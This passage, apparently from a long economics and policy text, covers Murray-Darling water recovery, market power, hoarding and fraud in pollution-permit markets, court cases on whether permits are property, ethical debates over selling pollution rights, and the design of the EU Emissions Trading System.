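Some works succeeded, including those at Chowilla in South Australia and Hattah Lakes in Victoria. Others met local opposition, rising costs or both. The National Farmers' Federation (2023) cited an official forecast of a shortfall of about 315 gigalitres. Parliament then extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. Country News' *Report indicates southern basin shortfall* later gave the authority's estimate as 255 to 355 gigalitres.

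In its draft determination in October 2026, the authority put the figure at 265, so the projects will deliver about 56 percent of what the states promised. On 4 December, Kelly reported that the authority had not yet set the final amount and that the water minister, Murray Watt, had not decided how to cover it. The final determination is due to Watt by the end of the month.

The correction applies only to future years, so nobody has to make up the earlier shortfall. If the government would otherwise have recovered the water by July 2019, when the new limits took effect, a gap of 265 gigalitres a year adds up to almost 2,000 gigalitres by the end of 2026. Crediting each project only after it was working would have avoided the shortfall, but the government would have had to buy more water in the meantime.

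Victorian farmers want new works to fill the gap. In Beef Central's *Victorian Farmers call for Govt to rule out further water buybacks* (2026), James Leahy of the Victorian Farmers Federation says that floodplains such as Lindsay and Wallpolla need infrastructure because running the river high enough to reach them would flood farms. He blames rigid deadlines for the withdrawal of some projects. He is probably right about those floodplains. But the higher limit has already allowed irrigators to keep the water, so unless the government builds works or buys water, the river will get neither.

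The federation has also asked Victoria not to allow higher flows on the Murray and Goulburn until the federal government rules out buybacks. If the state agrees, more of the water the federal government already owns will stay in the channel, where it can't reach the wetlands.

### The last 45 gigalitres

The government had promised another 450 gigalitres on top of the 2,750, largely to win South Australia's support for the plan. The programme depended on efficiency works for its first decade, and Watt says it had contracted only 2 gigalitres when his government took office in 2022. Parliament allowed purchases in 2023. By March 2026 the total was 221.2 gigalitres, according to the Murray–Darling Basin Authority, and the government expected it to pass 400 by the end of the year. The government plans to get the last 45 by December 2027 from offers made in earlier tenders, up to 10 in the north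 and about 35 in the south. It has added $50 million to its fund for affected towns, bringing it to $350 million.

Two reviews will influence what happens next. The authority received nearly 2,500 submissions on the Basin Plan and must send its recommendations to the government by the end of 2026. Almost everyone wanted the water already recovered to be used better, but they disagreed about recovering more. Some northern irrigators fear that new rules to keep rivers flowing will make their entitlements less reliable, and call this taking water "by stealth". A rule that delays pumping until a river has risen further can reduce the water a farmer gets without changing the size of his entitlement on paper. The South Australian Government (2026) insists on full recovery and accepts buybacks where works aren't enough.

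The other review covers the Water Act. Its interim report came out on 5 November and its final report is due in February 2027, according to the New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026). Bulling (2026), in *Water Act review*, welcomes a recommendation to make the Act's environmental priority clearer. She also reports proposals for new water institutions led by First Nations, whose claims the states ignored when they handed out licences. Lana Hartwig and colleagues found in 2020 that Aboriginal organisations held about 0.2 percent of the available surface water in the New South Wales part of the Basin. New Zealand also ignored Māori fishing rights at first, but later settled with quota and money.

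Bulling, who works for an environmental law group, complains that the interim report doesn't properly address Walker's findings or assess whether the current limits leave enough water for the rivers. Submissions close on 17 December.

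## Market power, hoarding and fraud in permit markets from 2000

During the drought of the late 2010s, many Murray-Darling irrigators suspected investors of buying water and holding it back to push up the price. Similar suspicions arise in most permit markets. A cap is meant to make permits scarce, and a company that controls many of them may be able to make them scarcer.

### When one seller can move the price

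Montgomery's proof that the initial allocation doesn't affect the total cost assumes that no trader is big enough to influence the price. Hahn modeled a market with one such trader in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1982), which became a journal article in 1984. The large firm chooses how many permits to buy or sell, knowing how the price will respond, while the small firms take the price as given.

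Take plants A and B from the earlier example, with the same costs and the same cap of 100 tonnes, but suppose B is now hundreds of small plants. Each extra permit A sells lowers the price of all its permits by $3. It therefore stops selling when

price − 3 × permits sold = A's cost of cutting one more tonne.

| Permits A receives | A's trade | Price | A cuts, tonnes | Small plants cut, tonnes | Total cost of the cuts |
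|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys 14.3 | $43 | 85.7 | 14.3 | $3,980 |
| 25 | None | $75 | 75 | 25 | $3,750 |
| 50 | Sells 14.3 | $107 | 64.3 | 35.7 | $3,980 |
| 100 | Sells 42.9 | $171 | 42.9 | 57.1 | $5,816 |

Emissions are 100 tonnes in every row, so the cap still holds. But if A receives all the permits, the cuts cost more than the $5,000 they would cost if the government ordered each side to cut 50 tonnes. A could cut another tonne for $43 and sell the permit for about $171, but it doesn't, because the sale would lower the price of the other 43 permits it sells.

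In an earlier version of the model, Hahn (1981) proved that the waste grows as the large firm's allocation moves further above or below the number of permits it would use in a competitive market, which is 25 here. A huge polluter that starts with that number has nothing to sell and no reason to move the price. A regulator could in theory give it that number, but would first have to know every firm's abatement costs, and permits were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

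Hahn and Stavins (2010) found in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* that the initial allocation did not affect the outcome in some but not all real programmes. The American sulfur dioxide market looked vulnerable to market power because four companies received 43 percent of the allowances for 1995 to 1999. Montero (2009) reports in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that these companies bought heavily after 2000, which doesn't fit a plan to sell at inflated prices, and that total emissions stayed close to what a competitive market would have produced.

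### Saving, hoarding and shutting out rivals

A large stock of unused permits doesn't prove that anyone is manipulating the market. Suppose a permit costs $100 today and the interest rate is 10 percent. A company that expects the price to exceed $110 next year has an ordinary financial reason to keep, or "bank," a spare permit.

A company that hoards permits keeps them off the market because selling them would lower the price of the others it sells. Anyone who can measure its abatement costs can tell hoarding from banking. A company that is only banking keeps cutting emissions until another tonne would cost as much to cut as a permit, while a hoarder stops well before that, as plant A does at $43 a tonne.

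Hoarding is easier for sellers than for buyers. In Montero and Matti Liski's model, a large seller that started with all the spare permits raised the opening price by 55 percent and total costs by 28 percent. A large buyer that started with none could lower the price only slightly, and raised total costs by 7 percent. The other firms knew it would have to buy more permits later, so they held on to theirs until it did.

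A company may also buy permits to hurt a competitor. Suppose a cement maker spends $500,000 on permits it doesn't need, which forces a local rival to produce less. If the price of cement then rises by $1 a tonne and the company sells 800,000 tonnes, it gains $300,000 overall. The scheme fails if customers can buy cement from producers that don't need the permits. Trading records may not reveal the scheme. In one of Montero's worked examples, other effects exactly cancel the change in the number of permits the large firm trades.

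### Los Angeles runs out of credits

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) opened in 1994 and covered about 390 factories, refineries and power stations around Los Angeles. Each credit allowed its holder to emit one pound of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, in one particular year. Companies could not save unused credits for later years.

The local air regulator let companies base their free credits on their busiest year from 1989 to 1992. EPA's evaluation of the programme, *Lessons in Environmental Markets and Innovation* (2002), found that early allocations were 40 to 60 percent above actual emissions. The total number of credits shrank every year, but they stayed so cheap that by 1998 companies were installing pollution controls at only about a fifth of the expected rate.

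The surplus ran out around 1999. The next summer a drought cut the supply of hydroelectric power from the Northwest, and old gas-fired stations in Los Angeles had to run much more than usual. A credit for the year 2000 cost an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999 and more than $45,000 in 2000.

Some electricity companies stood to gain from expensive credits because California paid every generator the price bid by the most expensive one it needed. If credits cost $20 a pound and the most expensive generator emits 5 pounds per megawatt-hour, its credits add $100 to the price of each megawatt-hour. A cleaner generator that emits 0.1 pounds pays $2 for credits and receives the same $100, and a generator outside the Los Angeles area needs no credits. In a presentation on the crisis, Wyman cites a draft estimate by state energy officials that credits added between $500 million and $2 billion to the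 cost of power that summer.

Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, looked for signs of this strategy in 1,792 credit purchases. Companies with power stations both inside and outside the Los Angeles area paid 21 to 27 percent more than other buyers for 2000 credits, and 25 to 30 percent more for 2001 credits. They paid no more than other buyers for credits from earlier years.

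Kolstad and Wolak also inferred the generators' costs from their electricity bids. An extra dollar of fuel raised the inferred cost by about a dollar, but an extra dollar of credits raised it by less. They concluded that generators had used credits mainly to justify high bids in case a regulator asked about them.

Montero suggests that the generators may have paid high prices for a more innocent reason, because they were in a hurry to sell expensive electricity and bargained badly, but he concedes that this doesn't fully explain the bids. The evidence of manipulation is fairly good, but paying a quarter more than other buyers can't account for a tenfold rise in the price of credits, most of which probably came from the shortage.

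Several people told EPA that brokers had hoarded credits and traded among themselves to create an appearance of demand, which the brokers denied. Some false demand was accidental, as when one facility asked three brokers to find it the same credits and sellers thought there were three buyers. Anne Sholtz ran an online credit exchange that, LawFuel reports, closed in bankruptcy in August 2002. A federal court later convicted her of fraud over a multimillion-dollar credit deal.

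In May 2001 the regulator took power stations out of the market and required them to install pollution controls. They could pay a fee of $15,000 a ton for emissions above their allocation. Companies also had to register trades promptly so that others could see the price. Credit prices settled afterwards.

EPA thought that allowing banking to prevent such a shortage could have made things worse in Los Angeles, because companies would have saved the surplus credits from the early years and put off pollution controls even longer.

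### Stealing tax with allowances

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005, and by 2009 criminals were using it to steal value-added tax (VAT). European businesses add VAT to their prices and pass it on to the government, and business customers can claim back the VAT they pay. Sales of allowances from one EU country to another carried no VAT.

Suppose a fraudster in France buys 100,000 allowances from a Danish seller at €15 each, for €1.5 million. He sells them to a French company at €14.50 each plus 20 percent VAT, and receives €1.74 million. He owes the government the €290,000 in VAT but disappears without paying. He has made €240,000 despite selling at a loss, and the government refunds the buyer €290,000 that it never received.

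Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, blames the tax rules rather than emissions trading, because criminals had long committed the same tax fraud with mobile phones and computer chips. He is right about the cause, but allowances were unusually convenient because fraudsters had nothing to ship and could repeat the fraud within hours.

Carbon credit fraud caused losses of more than 5 billion euros in 2008 and 2009, according to Europol's *Carbon credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009). Police estimated that up to 90 percent of all trading in some countries was fraudulent, as reported in EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions*. After France, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain changed their tax rules, trading there fell by up to 90 percent.

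The lasting remedy was to make the buyer responsible for the VAT. A business that buys allowances now owes the tax and reclaims it in the same accounts, so the seller never holds tax owed to the government.

### Breaking into the registries

An allowance exists only as an entry in an electronic registry of who owns what. Until 2012, each of the 30 participating countries ran its own registry. A thief who broke into the least secure one could quickly sell the stolen allowances to buyers anywhere in the market.

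In early 2010 a few German companies answered a fake email asking for their account details. That November thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the account of Holcim, a cement maker, in Romania's registry. In January 2011 another 475,000 disappeared from the Czech registry. EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* reported that the month's thefts might total two million allowances. The European Commission stopped nearly all transfers at every registry in the EU on 19 January.

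The stolen allowances should have been easy to find, because every allowance had a serial number and none could leave the system. But Sartor explains that it was unclear who bore the loss when someone unknowingly bought a stolen one, and the Commission said it had no mandate to publish a list of them. Only about half of the national registries had adopted new minimum security rules, which included identity checks on people opening accounts.

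The EU replaced the national registries with a single one in 2012 and required a second person or device to confirm transfers. According to Carbon Pulse, EU auditors found in 2015 that the new security measures had helped, but they wanted further improvements.

These thefts didn't raise emissions, because the final holder of a stolen allowance could still surrender it only once. A loophole discovered in March 2010 was potentially more serious. A Hungarian company had surrendered credits from emission-cutting projects abroad, and Hungary then resold them. The credits began trading in the EU market again. If the registries had accepted them a second time, one credit could have covered two tonnes of emissions. The Commission changed the rules so that used credits had to stay in a separate account.

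### Water brokers

Australia's competition regulator investigated the Murray-Darling water market from 2019 and published its final report in March 2021. It didn't establish that large investors had manipulated prices, but it found that weak rules and poor records would have made manipulation hard to detect. Brokers needed no licence, and some traded water for themselves while acting for clients. Each state kept its own records, and many trades had missing or unreliable prices.

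Parliament responded in 2023 by banning market manipulation, widening the ban on insider trading and providing for a compulsory code of conduct for brokers. Inside information is valuable in this market because an official who knows tomorrow's allocation will be generous can sell water today, before the price drops. The regulator had wanted a single agency to oversee the whole market, but the government divided the work among existing bodies.

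### Iceland's 12 percent ceiling

Icelandic law limited each company, together with any connected companies, to 12 percent of the country's total quota by value. It also set limits for individual species, such as 12 percent for cod and 20 percent for haddock.

In November 2021 the fisheries directorate calculated that Brim held just over 13 percent, after a very large capelin quota raised the value of its holdings. Brim got back under the ceiling by selling quota to Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur, a company controlled by Brim's chief executive, Guðmundur Kristjánsson. Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur was also Brim's largest shareholder, but it owned less than half of Brim, and the law generally treated companies as connected only if one held a majority of the other.

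Two other large fishing companies, Samherji and Síldarvinnslan, would also have exceeded 12 percent if the directorate had counted them together. Samherji owned about a third of Síldarvinnslan.

A company with 12 or even 20 percent of Iceland's quota can't set the price of cod, because cod sells on a world market. It has more influence over the rent that small boats pay for quota. The ceiling was also meant to stop a few families from controlling an industry that many towns depend on, and a limit that doesn't count a 44 percent stake does little to prevent that.

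### Limits, auctions and supervision

California's carbon market, which held its first auction in 2012, has a ceiling that adjusts to the size of the market. A company may hold

0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × (year's allowances − 25 million).

If the state issues 300 million allowances, the holding limit is about 9.4 million, or 3 percent. Large polluters can hold more to cover their own emissions, because the limit would otherwise stop them from complying. Companies must disclose their corporate connections, which makes it harder to split a large holding among subsidiaries. It is hard to say how much the limit achieves, because nobody has observed the same market without it.

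Auctions prevent a government from handing one company a dominant share, but large buyers can still manipulate them. If all permits sell at one price, a big company can gain by bidding for fewer than it needs, or by staying away and buying from the winners afterwards. Montero designed an auction that gives companies rebates. After its rebate, each company pays exactly what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders, so it does best by bidding honestly.

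He tested the idea in a simulation of five polluters on a Chilean river. Their abatement costs were $3.8 million a year, compared with $11.7 million if each had to meet the same limit on the concentration of its waste. But most of that saving could come from shifting abatement to the polluters that can do it most cheaply. The simulation also assumed that everyone bids honestly, so it can't show how real companies would behave.

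Since 2018 the EU has treated allowances as financial instruments, so its main rules against market abuse apply to them and traders must report their positions. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, found no material weaknesses in a review covered by Table.Media's *EU market supervision* (2022), and no significant problem in 2024, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2025). EU law now requires ESMA to monitor price swings, auctions and trading regularly, according to its *Carbon markets report 2026* (2026).

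These results are reassuring, but they can't show how much manipulation the supervision prevents. The evidence for the VAT reform is much stronger, because trading collapsed as soon as the reform made the fraud unprofitable.

### Companies that don't trade

A permit market can also waste money when everyone is honest. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, studied 2.8 million records from the EU registries between 2005 and 2022. In an average year, 37 percent of companies that had to surrender allowances did not trade, and many stayed out year after year. Some of them probably could have saved money by trading, as plants A and B did.

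The figure is somewhat too high because the records don't show which companies belong to the same group. If a group trades through one subsidiary, the others look inactive. The share fell to about 23 percent in the most recent years.

Companies that did buy often waited until April, when they had to surrender allowances for the previous year. Their net purchases that month were nearly eighteen times those of a typical month, and since 2008 the price had risen by an average of about 9 percent each April. In a market without frictions, traders would buy in March to profit from the predictable rise, and their buying would remove it. Borri and colleagues say the rise persists because trading is costly for small companies and because banks and other dealers are willing to supply only a limited number of allowances at once.

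By one estimate, late buyers in the EU market pay about €237 million a year extra. In the same model, dividing companies into four groups with different deadlines cuts this to about €140 million without changing the cap. The EU has since moved the deadline to the end of September, but it is still the same day for everyone. Los Angeles had already staggered its deadlines, with two groups of companies whose compliance years ended six months apart. That may have helped in ordinary years, but in 2000 both groups were short of credits.

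## Permits as property or as revocable permission, in the courts from 2003

A company can lose the value of its permits through government action as well as theft. Congress allowed for this when it created sulfur dioxide allowances in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance is "a limited authorization to emit sulfur dioxide" and "does not constitute a property right". The United States keeps the power to limit or end the authorization.

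The wording was a precaution against claims under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. If allowances were property, their owners might demand payment whenever Congress tightened the cap. Austin (1996), in *Tradable emissions programs*, thought such a claim would probably fail. But the Supreme Court had never given a coherent definition of private property, and losing could cost the government a great deal of money. Los Angeles copied the disclaimer for its RECLAIM credits. Companies could trade them and borrow against them, but a credit was not "a security or other form of property".

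A later case about peanut quotas supports Austin's view. American farmers could sell or lease their quotas until Congress abolished them in 2002, and some holders sued for more compensation than Congress had offered. In 2005 a federal appeals court agreed that the quotas were property but awarded the holders nothing, because the government had created the quotas and kept the power to withdraw them.

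### How the sulfur dioxide market ended

The 1990 law didn't let the EPA tighten the cap, so President George W. Bush asked Congress for a much lower one in 2002. The bill died in committee in March 2005. The EPA had proposed its own rule in December 2003 and issued the final version, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, in May 2005. The rule would have cut sulfur dioxide emissions to 70 percent below their 2003 level.

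The EPA planned to do this by changing how much pollution an allowance covered. In the eastern states under the rule, an allowance issued for a year before 2010 would cover a full ton, one issued for 2010 to 2014 would cover half a ton, and later ones would cover about a third of a ton. Companies therefore had a strong reason to save their old allowances, and the price more than quadrupled between early 2004 and late 2005. Damaged coal railways and two hurricanes that shut down gas production also helped push it up.

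North Carolina and several power companies challenged the rule in court. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that keep other states from meeting air-quality standards. Under the EPA's rule, a power station upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from far away and continue polluting North Carolina's air. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *North Carolina v. EPA* on 11 July 2008.

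The judges also decided that the EPA couldn't reduce what a 1990 allowance covered. The statute reserves that power to "the United States", and Congress had never given it to the agency. Because the statute denied that allowances were property, Congress could have tightened the cap without paying anyone, but it had not done so.

In December 2008 the court let the rule stay in force until the EPA could replace it. The EPA finished the replacement in July 2011. It gave each state its own cap and allowed only limited trading between states. It also used new allowances, so the old ones could not be used to comply. After more litigation, the Supreme Court largely upheld the replacement rule in 2014.

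Schmalensee and Stavins give the prices, which show what happened to a company that had banked 10,000 allowances:

| | Price of an allowance | Value of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA auction, 2004 | $273 | $2.73 million |
| EPA auction, 2005 | $703 | $7.03 million |
| Peak, 2005 | Over $1,200 | Over $12 million |
| Before the ruling, 11 July 2008 | $315 | $3.15 million |
| After the ruling, same day | $115 | $1.15 million |
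| EPA auction, 2009 | $70 | $700,000 |
| EPA auction, 2012 | $0.56 | $5,600 |

How much this hurt a company depended on how it had obtained its allowances. A company that had received them free and saved them after switching to cheaper coal lost a windfall. One that had built a scrubber early, counting on selling the spare allowances, lost part of its investment. One that had bought allowances at the 2005 auction lost nearly everything it had paid.

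Stricter limits need not have made the American allowances worthless. In the two-plant example, 100 permits at $75 are worth $7,500. If the government cancels a fifth of them, the price rises to $90 and the remaining 80 are worth $7,200, or 96 percent of the original total. The plants also spend $1,650 more on cutting pollution. The American allowances lost their value because they couldn't be used to meet the new limits. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that investors will trust later pollution markets less as a result.

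### Who bears the loss when someone steals an allowance

In January 2010, Armstrong, a German maker of floor coverings, lost 21,000 EU carbon allowances to an email fraud. They went to Winnington, a trading company in the north of England that had no part in the fraud and immediately sold them on. The EU directive that created the allowances didn't settle whether anyone could own one, so the High Court of Justice had to decide this under English law in *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012).

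The judge applied a test from *Re Celtic Extraction*, an earlier case about waste licences. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, lists its three parts: a statute must give the holder an exemption from a fine, the holder must be able to transfer that exemption, and the exemption must be worth something. Allowances met all three, so they were property, and Armstrong won a judgment for money. Winnington couldn't rely on the usual protection for an innocent buyer because the judge found that it hadn't checked the seller carefully enough.

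The lawyers Chambers and Buckingham, in *Intangible Property and Proprietary Restitution in the High Court*, complained that the case "raises as many questions as it answers". One was what kind of property an allowance is. English law traditionally had two kinds of personal property: things people can physically possess, and claims against somebody else, such as debts. An allowance doesn't fit comfortably into either group, and the courts later had the same trouble with bitcoin. Parliament responded with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, under which something can be personal property in England, Wales and Northern Ireland even if it belongs to neither group.

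Since 2013, EU registry rules have made anyone who buys an allowance in good faith its owner, even if it was stolen or the seller otherwise had no right to sell it. The EU later classified allowances as financial instruments, but whether they are property still depends mostly on each country's law.

None of this protects a holder from the state. A steel plant in Luxembourg stopped production without telling the authorities in time, so it received free allowances for the following year. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Luxembourg could take them back without compensation, because they had never been valid allowances.

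In *Property Creation by Regulation*, Cole (2011) argued that regulation can create property rights in the air, where the law had been unclear. Armstrong's case is a good example, but such a right may bind other companies without binding the government.

### Farmers and fishermen against the state

Three farming businesses that irrigated with groundwater near Hillston in New South Wales tested how far the law protects a share against the state. In 2005 the state and federal governments agreed to cut entitlements in their area by 56 percent by 2016. In February 2008 the state replaced the farmers' licences with new ones for less water. The governments set aside $100 million for payments to licence holders, but no payment could exceed two-thirds of the value of the lost water.

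Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when property is acquired under federal law, and the farmers said they hadn't received them. The High Court of Australia rejected their claim by six to one in *ICM Agriculture Pty Ltd v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2009). Three of the six judges in the majority accepted that the old licences were "a species of property", since farmers could trade them and use them as security for loans. But these three called the entitlements "fragile", because the state could reduce them at any time and had done so before.

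The farmers lost because the state had made no "acquisition". It had always had the power to limit pumping, so it gained nothing by using it. In an earlier case, the federal government had stopped a company from mining under its leases. That was an acquisition because the government got its minerals back free of the company's rights. American farmers might have had a better argument because, as the High Court of Australia noted, the American constitution uses the word "taken", and destroying a property right can be a taking.

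New Zealand gives fishing quota a stronger legal form, with a title that owners can register and mortgage. But in 1997 its Court of Appeal pointed out that the law creating this property also lets the minister reduce the catch. Since quota changed to percentage shares in 1990, owners have had a secure claim to their share of the catch but not to a particular tonnage.

Under Iceland's fisheries law, by contrast, the fish stocks are the common property of the nation, and a quota gives nobody ownership or irrevocable control of the right to fish. But companies have bought, sold and borrowed against quotas for decades. In an advisory referendum in 2012, 83 percent of voters wanted the constitution to declare natural resources national property unless they were already privately owned, but parliament never adopted the draft constitution. The declaration in the fisheries law makes a higher fishing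 fee easier to defend, but it would help a government much less if it tried to cancel quotas people had bought at full price.

### How secure a permit should be

Secure permits encourage companies to cut pollution early. Suppose a company can cut a ton now for $180 and expects to sell the spare allowance for $220 next year. At 10 percent interest it needs $198 to break even, so it makes the cut. If there is a one-in-five chance that the government will cancel the allowance without payment, the company would receive only $176 on average and has no financial reason to cut early.

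For a fishing quota that yields a rent of R a year, a buyer will pay roughly

price = R/(r + h),

where r is the interest rate and h is the yearly chance of losing the quota. With a rent of $100 and an interest rate of 10 percent, a perfectly secure quota is worth $1,000. A 5 percent yearly chance of losing it brings that down to $667. Corbett Grainger and Christopher Costello found a gap of this kind in 2014. Compared with its yearly rent, quota sold for more in New Zealand than in the United States and Canada, where holders' rights are weaker.

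An owner who expects to lose his quota soon has less reason to leave fish in the sea. This is the usual argument that ownership makes people care for a resource, but it applies only weakly to someone with a small share, even if his title is secure.

The argument for weak rights is that governments often set the cap too high at first and need to correct it. If the United States had owed compensation in 2005 for cancelling two-thirds of its sulfur dioxide allowances, a single year's worth would have cost about $4.2 billion at that year's auction price. A government facing that bill might well leave the cap alone. Being stuck with a cap that is too high seems a more serious danger than losing some investment.

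A government can protect each holder's share from thieves, rivals and arbitrary confiscation while still changing the total, and with it the amount each holder receives. In 2004 Australia's governments also agreed on who would pay for cuts to irrigators' water. Irrigators bear losses from drier weather, and a government pays for cuts caused by changes in its own policy. If better science shows that less water can be taken from the river, irrigators bear the first 3 percent of any cut over ten years. The state pays for a third of the next 3 percent and the federal government for two-thirds, and they split anything beyond that equally.

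Under this formula, an irrigator with 1,000 megalitres who loses 10 percent because of better science gets no compensation for 30 megalitres of the loss. The state pays him for 30 and the federal government for 40. He knows in advance how much he stands to lose, but the governments still have a reason to put off large cuts.

### Selling permission to pollute

Some philosophers object to the sale itself, however secure the buyer's title. In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), Robert Goodin compared charging for pollution with the medieval church's sale of indulgences, which were supposed to reduce the punishment for sins. He argued that a government may be selling something that isn't its to sell, that payment can make a wrong look acceptable, and that limited permits may let some people do what others may not.

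Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made a similar case in the *New York Times* in December 1997. Governments had just agreed in Kyoto to limit greenhouse gases and to let richer countries trade their shares. Sandel distinguished a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is only a price. A rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and willingly pays the $100 fine is treating it as a fee. Sandel feared that trading would likewise remove the disapproval attached to polluting, and would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that cooperation between countries requires.

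Economists including Eric Maskin, Steven Shavell and Robert Stavins wrote to the newspaper to disagree with Sandel. The best reply is that ordinary regulation also permits pollution, usually for free. Letting every factory emit ten tons for free hardly shows more disapproval of pollution than charging for each ton. Anyone who objects to selling permits should object even more to giving them away, since polluters then get both permission to pollute and something to sell.

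This reply doesn't answer people who think the pollution should stop altogether, but they object to the cap. Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, separate the choice of a target from the means of enforcing it, a distinction they trace to Goodin. Goodin's worry that the air isn't the government's to sell is mainly about the target, because any limit above zero gives some of the air away.

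Economists can also reply that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself. Sandel later accepted this in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), noting that we all do it when we exhale and that the wrong lies in emitting too much. A permit system still fines excess emissions. An American power company may buy an allowance for a ton of sulfur dioxide, but it faces a penalty for any ton it emits without one. The hiker would be in a similar position if the canyon could safely hold a certain number of cans and he had bought the right to leave one of them.

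That defence depends on the cap being strict enough. The first sulfur dioxide cap was far too high, so companies that bought cheap allowances legally went on harming other people's health, and it is hard to say they did nothing wrong.

Heutel and Kelleher also discuss the objection that prices can drive out better motives. The standard evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, presumably because parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. This concern is real for households but weaker for power companies and factories, which mostly weren't cutting pollution out of guilt. The factories in Surat's permit market polluted less than those under the old rules.

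Economists answer the concern about shared sacrifice by arguing that a tonne cut in Russia helps the atmosphere as much as a tonne cut in Germany, and that the seller gains from the deal. This argument holds if the seller really cuts a tonne. But Russia's limit under the Kyoto Protocol was far above its emissions after its economy collapsed, so a country that bought Russia's spare permits could avoid cutting its own emissions without anyone else having to cut theirs.

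## The EU Emissions Trading System, 2005–2026

The European Union also promised cuts at Kyoto, and in 2005 it opened the EU Emissions Trading System to help achieve them. The system covers power stations, large factories, ships and flights within Europe, which produce about 40 percent of the EU's emissions. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that emissions in these sectors have halved since 2005. The system's contribution to that fall is harder to establish, because for most of its first fifteen years companies had more allowances than they needed.

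### From the cap to the penalty

The EU sets an emissions cap for each year, and one allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Governments auction about 57 percent of the allowances and give away the rest, mainly to manufacturers with foreign competitors. Most power stations have had to buy all their allowances since 2013. The European Commission's *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025) lists auctions on almost every weekday.

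A factory's free allowances depend on how much it makes and on a benchmark, which is the average emission rate of the cleanest 10 percent of plants making the same product. Suppose the benchmark for cement clinker is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. A plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker gets 700,000 free allowances. If it emits 850,000 tonnes, it needs another 150,000, which cost about €11 million at €75 each. If it emits 650,000 tonnes, it has 50,000 to sell. Under grandfathering, the dirtier plant would have received more.

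Most companies calculate their emissions from the fuel and materials they use. An accredited verifier checks the figures, and the report is due by the end of March. Companies choose and pay their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat used to choose their auditors, but national accreditation bodies supervise the European verifiers.

By the end of September, each company must surrender allowances for the previous year's emissions. If it falls short, it pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and the government publishes its name. The penalty doesn't work as a price ceiling, because the company must still surrender the missing allowances the following year.

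### Twenty-five national caps

In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government decided how many allowances to issue, subject to the European Commission's approval. Like fisheries ministers, governments had a reason to be generous to their own industries. They also had poor records of what individual plants emitted and relied heavily on the companies' own figures and forecasts.

The price of an allowance reached about €30 in April 2006. Then governments published the first verified emissions figures, which were lower than the number of allowances, and the price halved within weeks. Companies couldn't save these allowances for use after 2007, so by the end of that year they cost only a few cents each.

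A surplus of allowances can arise because governments issued too many or because companies cut their emissions. Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 percent below the number of allowances. They tentatively estimated that companies had cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes in each year, but also concluded that some governments had issued too many allowances.

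Power companies profited from free allowances by including their value in electricity prices. When allowances trade at €20 per tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour adds €18 to the price of each megawatt-hour because it could have sold the allowances instead, as in Montgomery's proof. Because of these profits, the EU decided to make power companies buy their allowances.

### Two billion spare allowances

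Governments issued fewer allowances for the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, and let companies save unused ones for later. Then the financial crisis closed factories, and emissions covered by the system fell by more than 11 percent in 2009. Companies could also surrender credits from projects abroad instead of allowances, though some of these credits were of doubtful quality. By 2013 companies had saved about 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen below €5.

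A single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones in 2013. It fell by 1.7 percent a year until 2020 and by 2.2 percent from 2021. The rate rose to 4.3 percent in 2024 and is due to reach 4.4 percent in 2028. These are percentages of a fixed amount rather than of the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year while the rate is unchanged. EU countries' share of the 2030 cap is 826 million tonnes. At 4.4 percent, it falls by roughly 85 million tonnes a year and reaches zero around 2039.

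### How the reserve works

Since 2019 the market stability reserve has taken in some of the surplus. Every spring the Commission publishes the number of allowances that companies held at the end of the previous year, and the result changes the auctions for twelve months from September:

| Allowances companies hold | Change to the auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the amount held |
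| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |

Companies held 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024, according to FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025). Withholding 24 percent of that number put about 276 million into the reserve. A year later companies held about 1,023.5 million, so the second row of the table applied for the first time. The reserve is taking 1,023.5 − 833 = 190.5 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, which matches the figure in The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). At 24 percent, it would have taken 246 million.

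The second row prevents a sudden jump in the number of allowances withheld. Without it, the reserve would withhold 200 million allowances if companies held 834 million, but none if they held 832 million.

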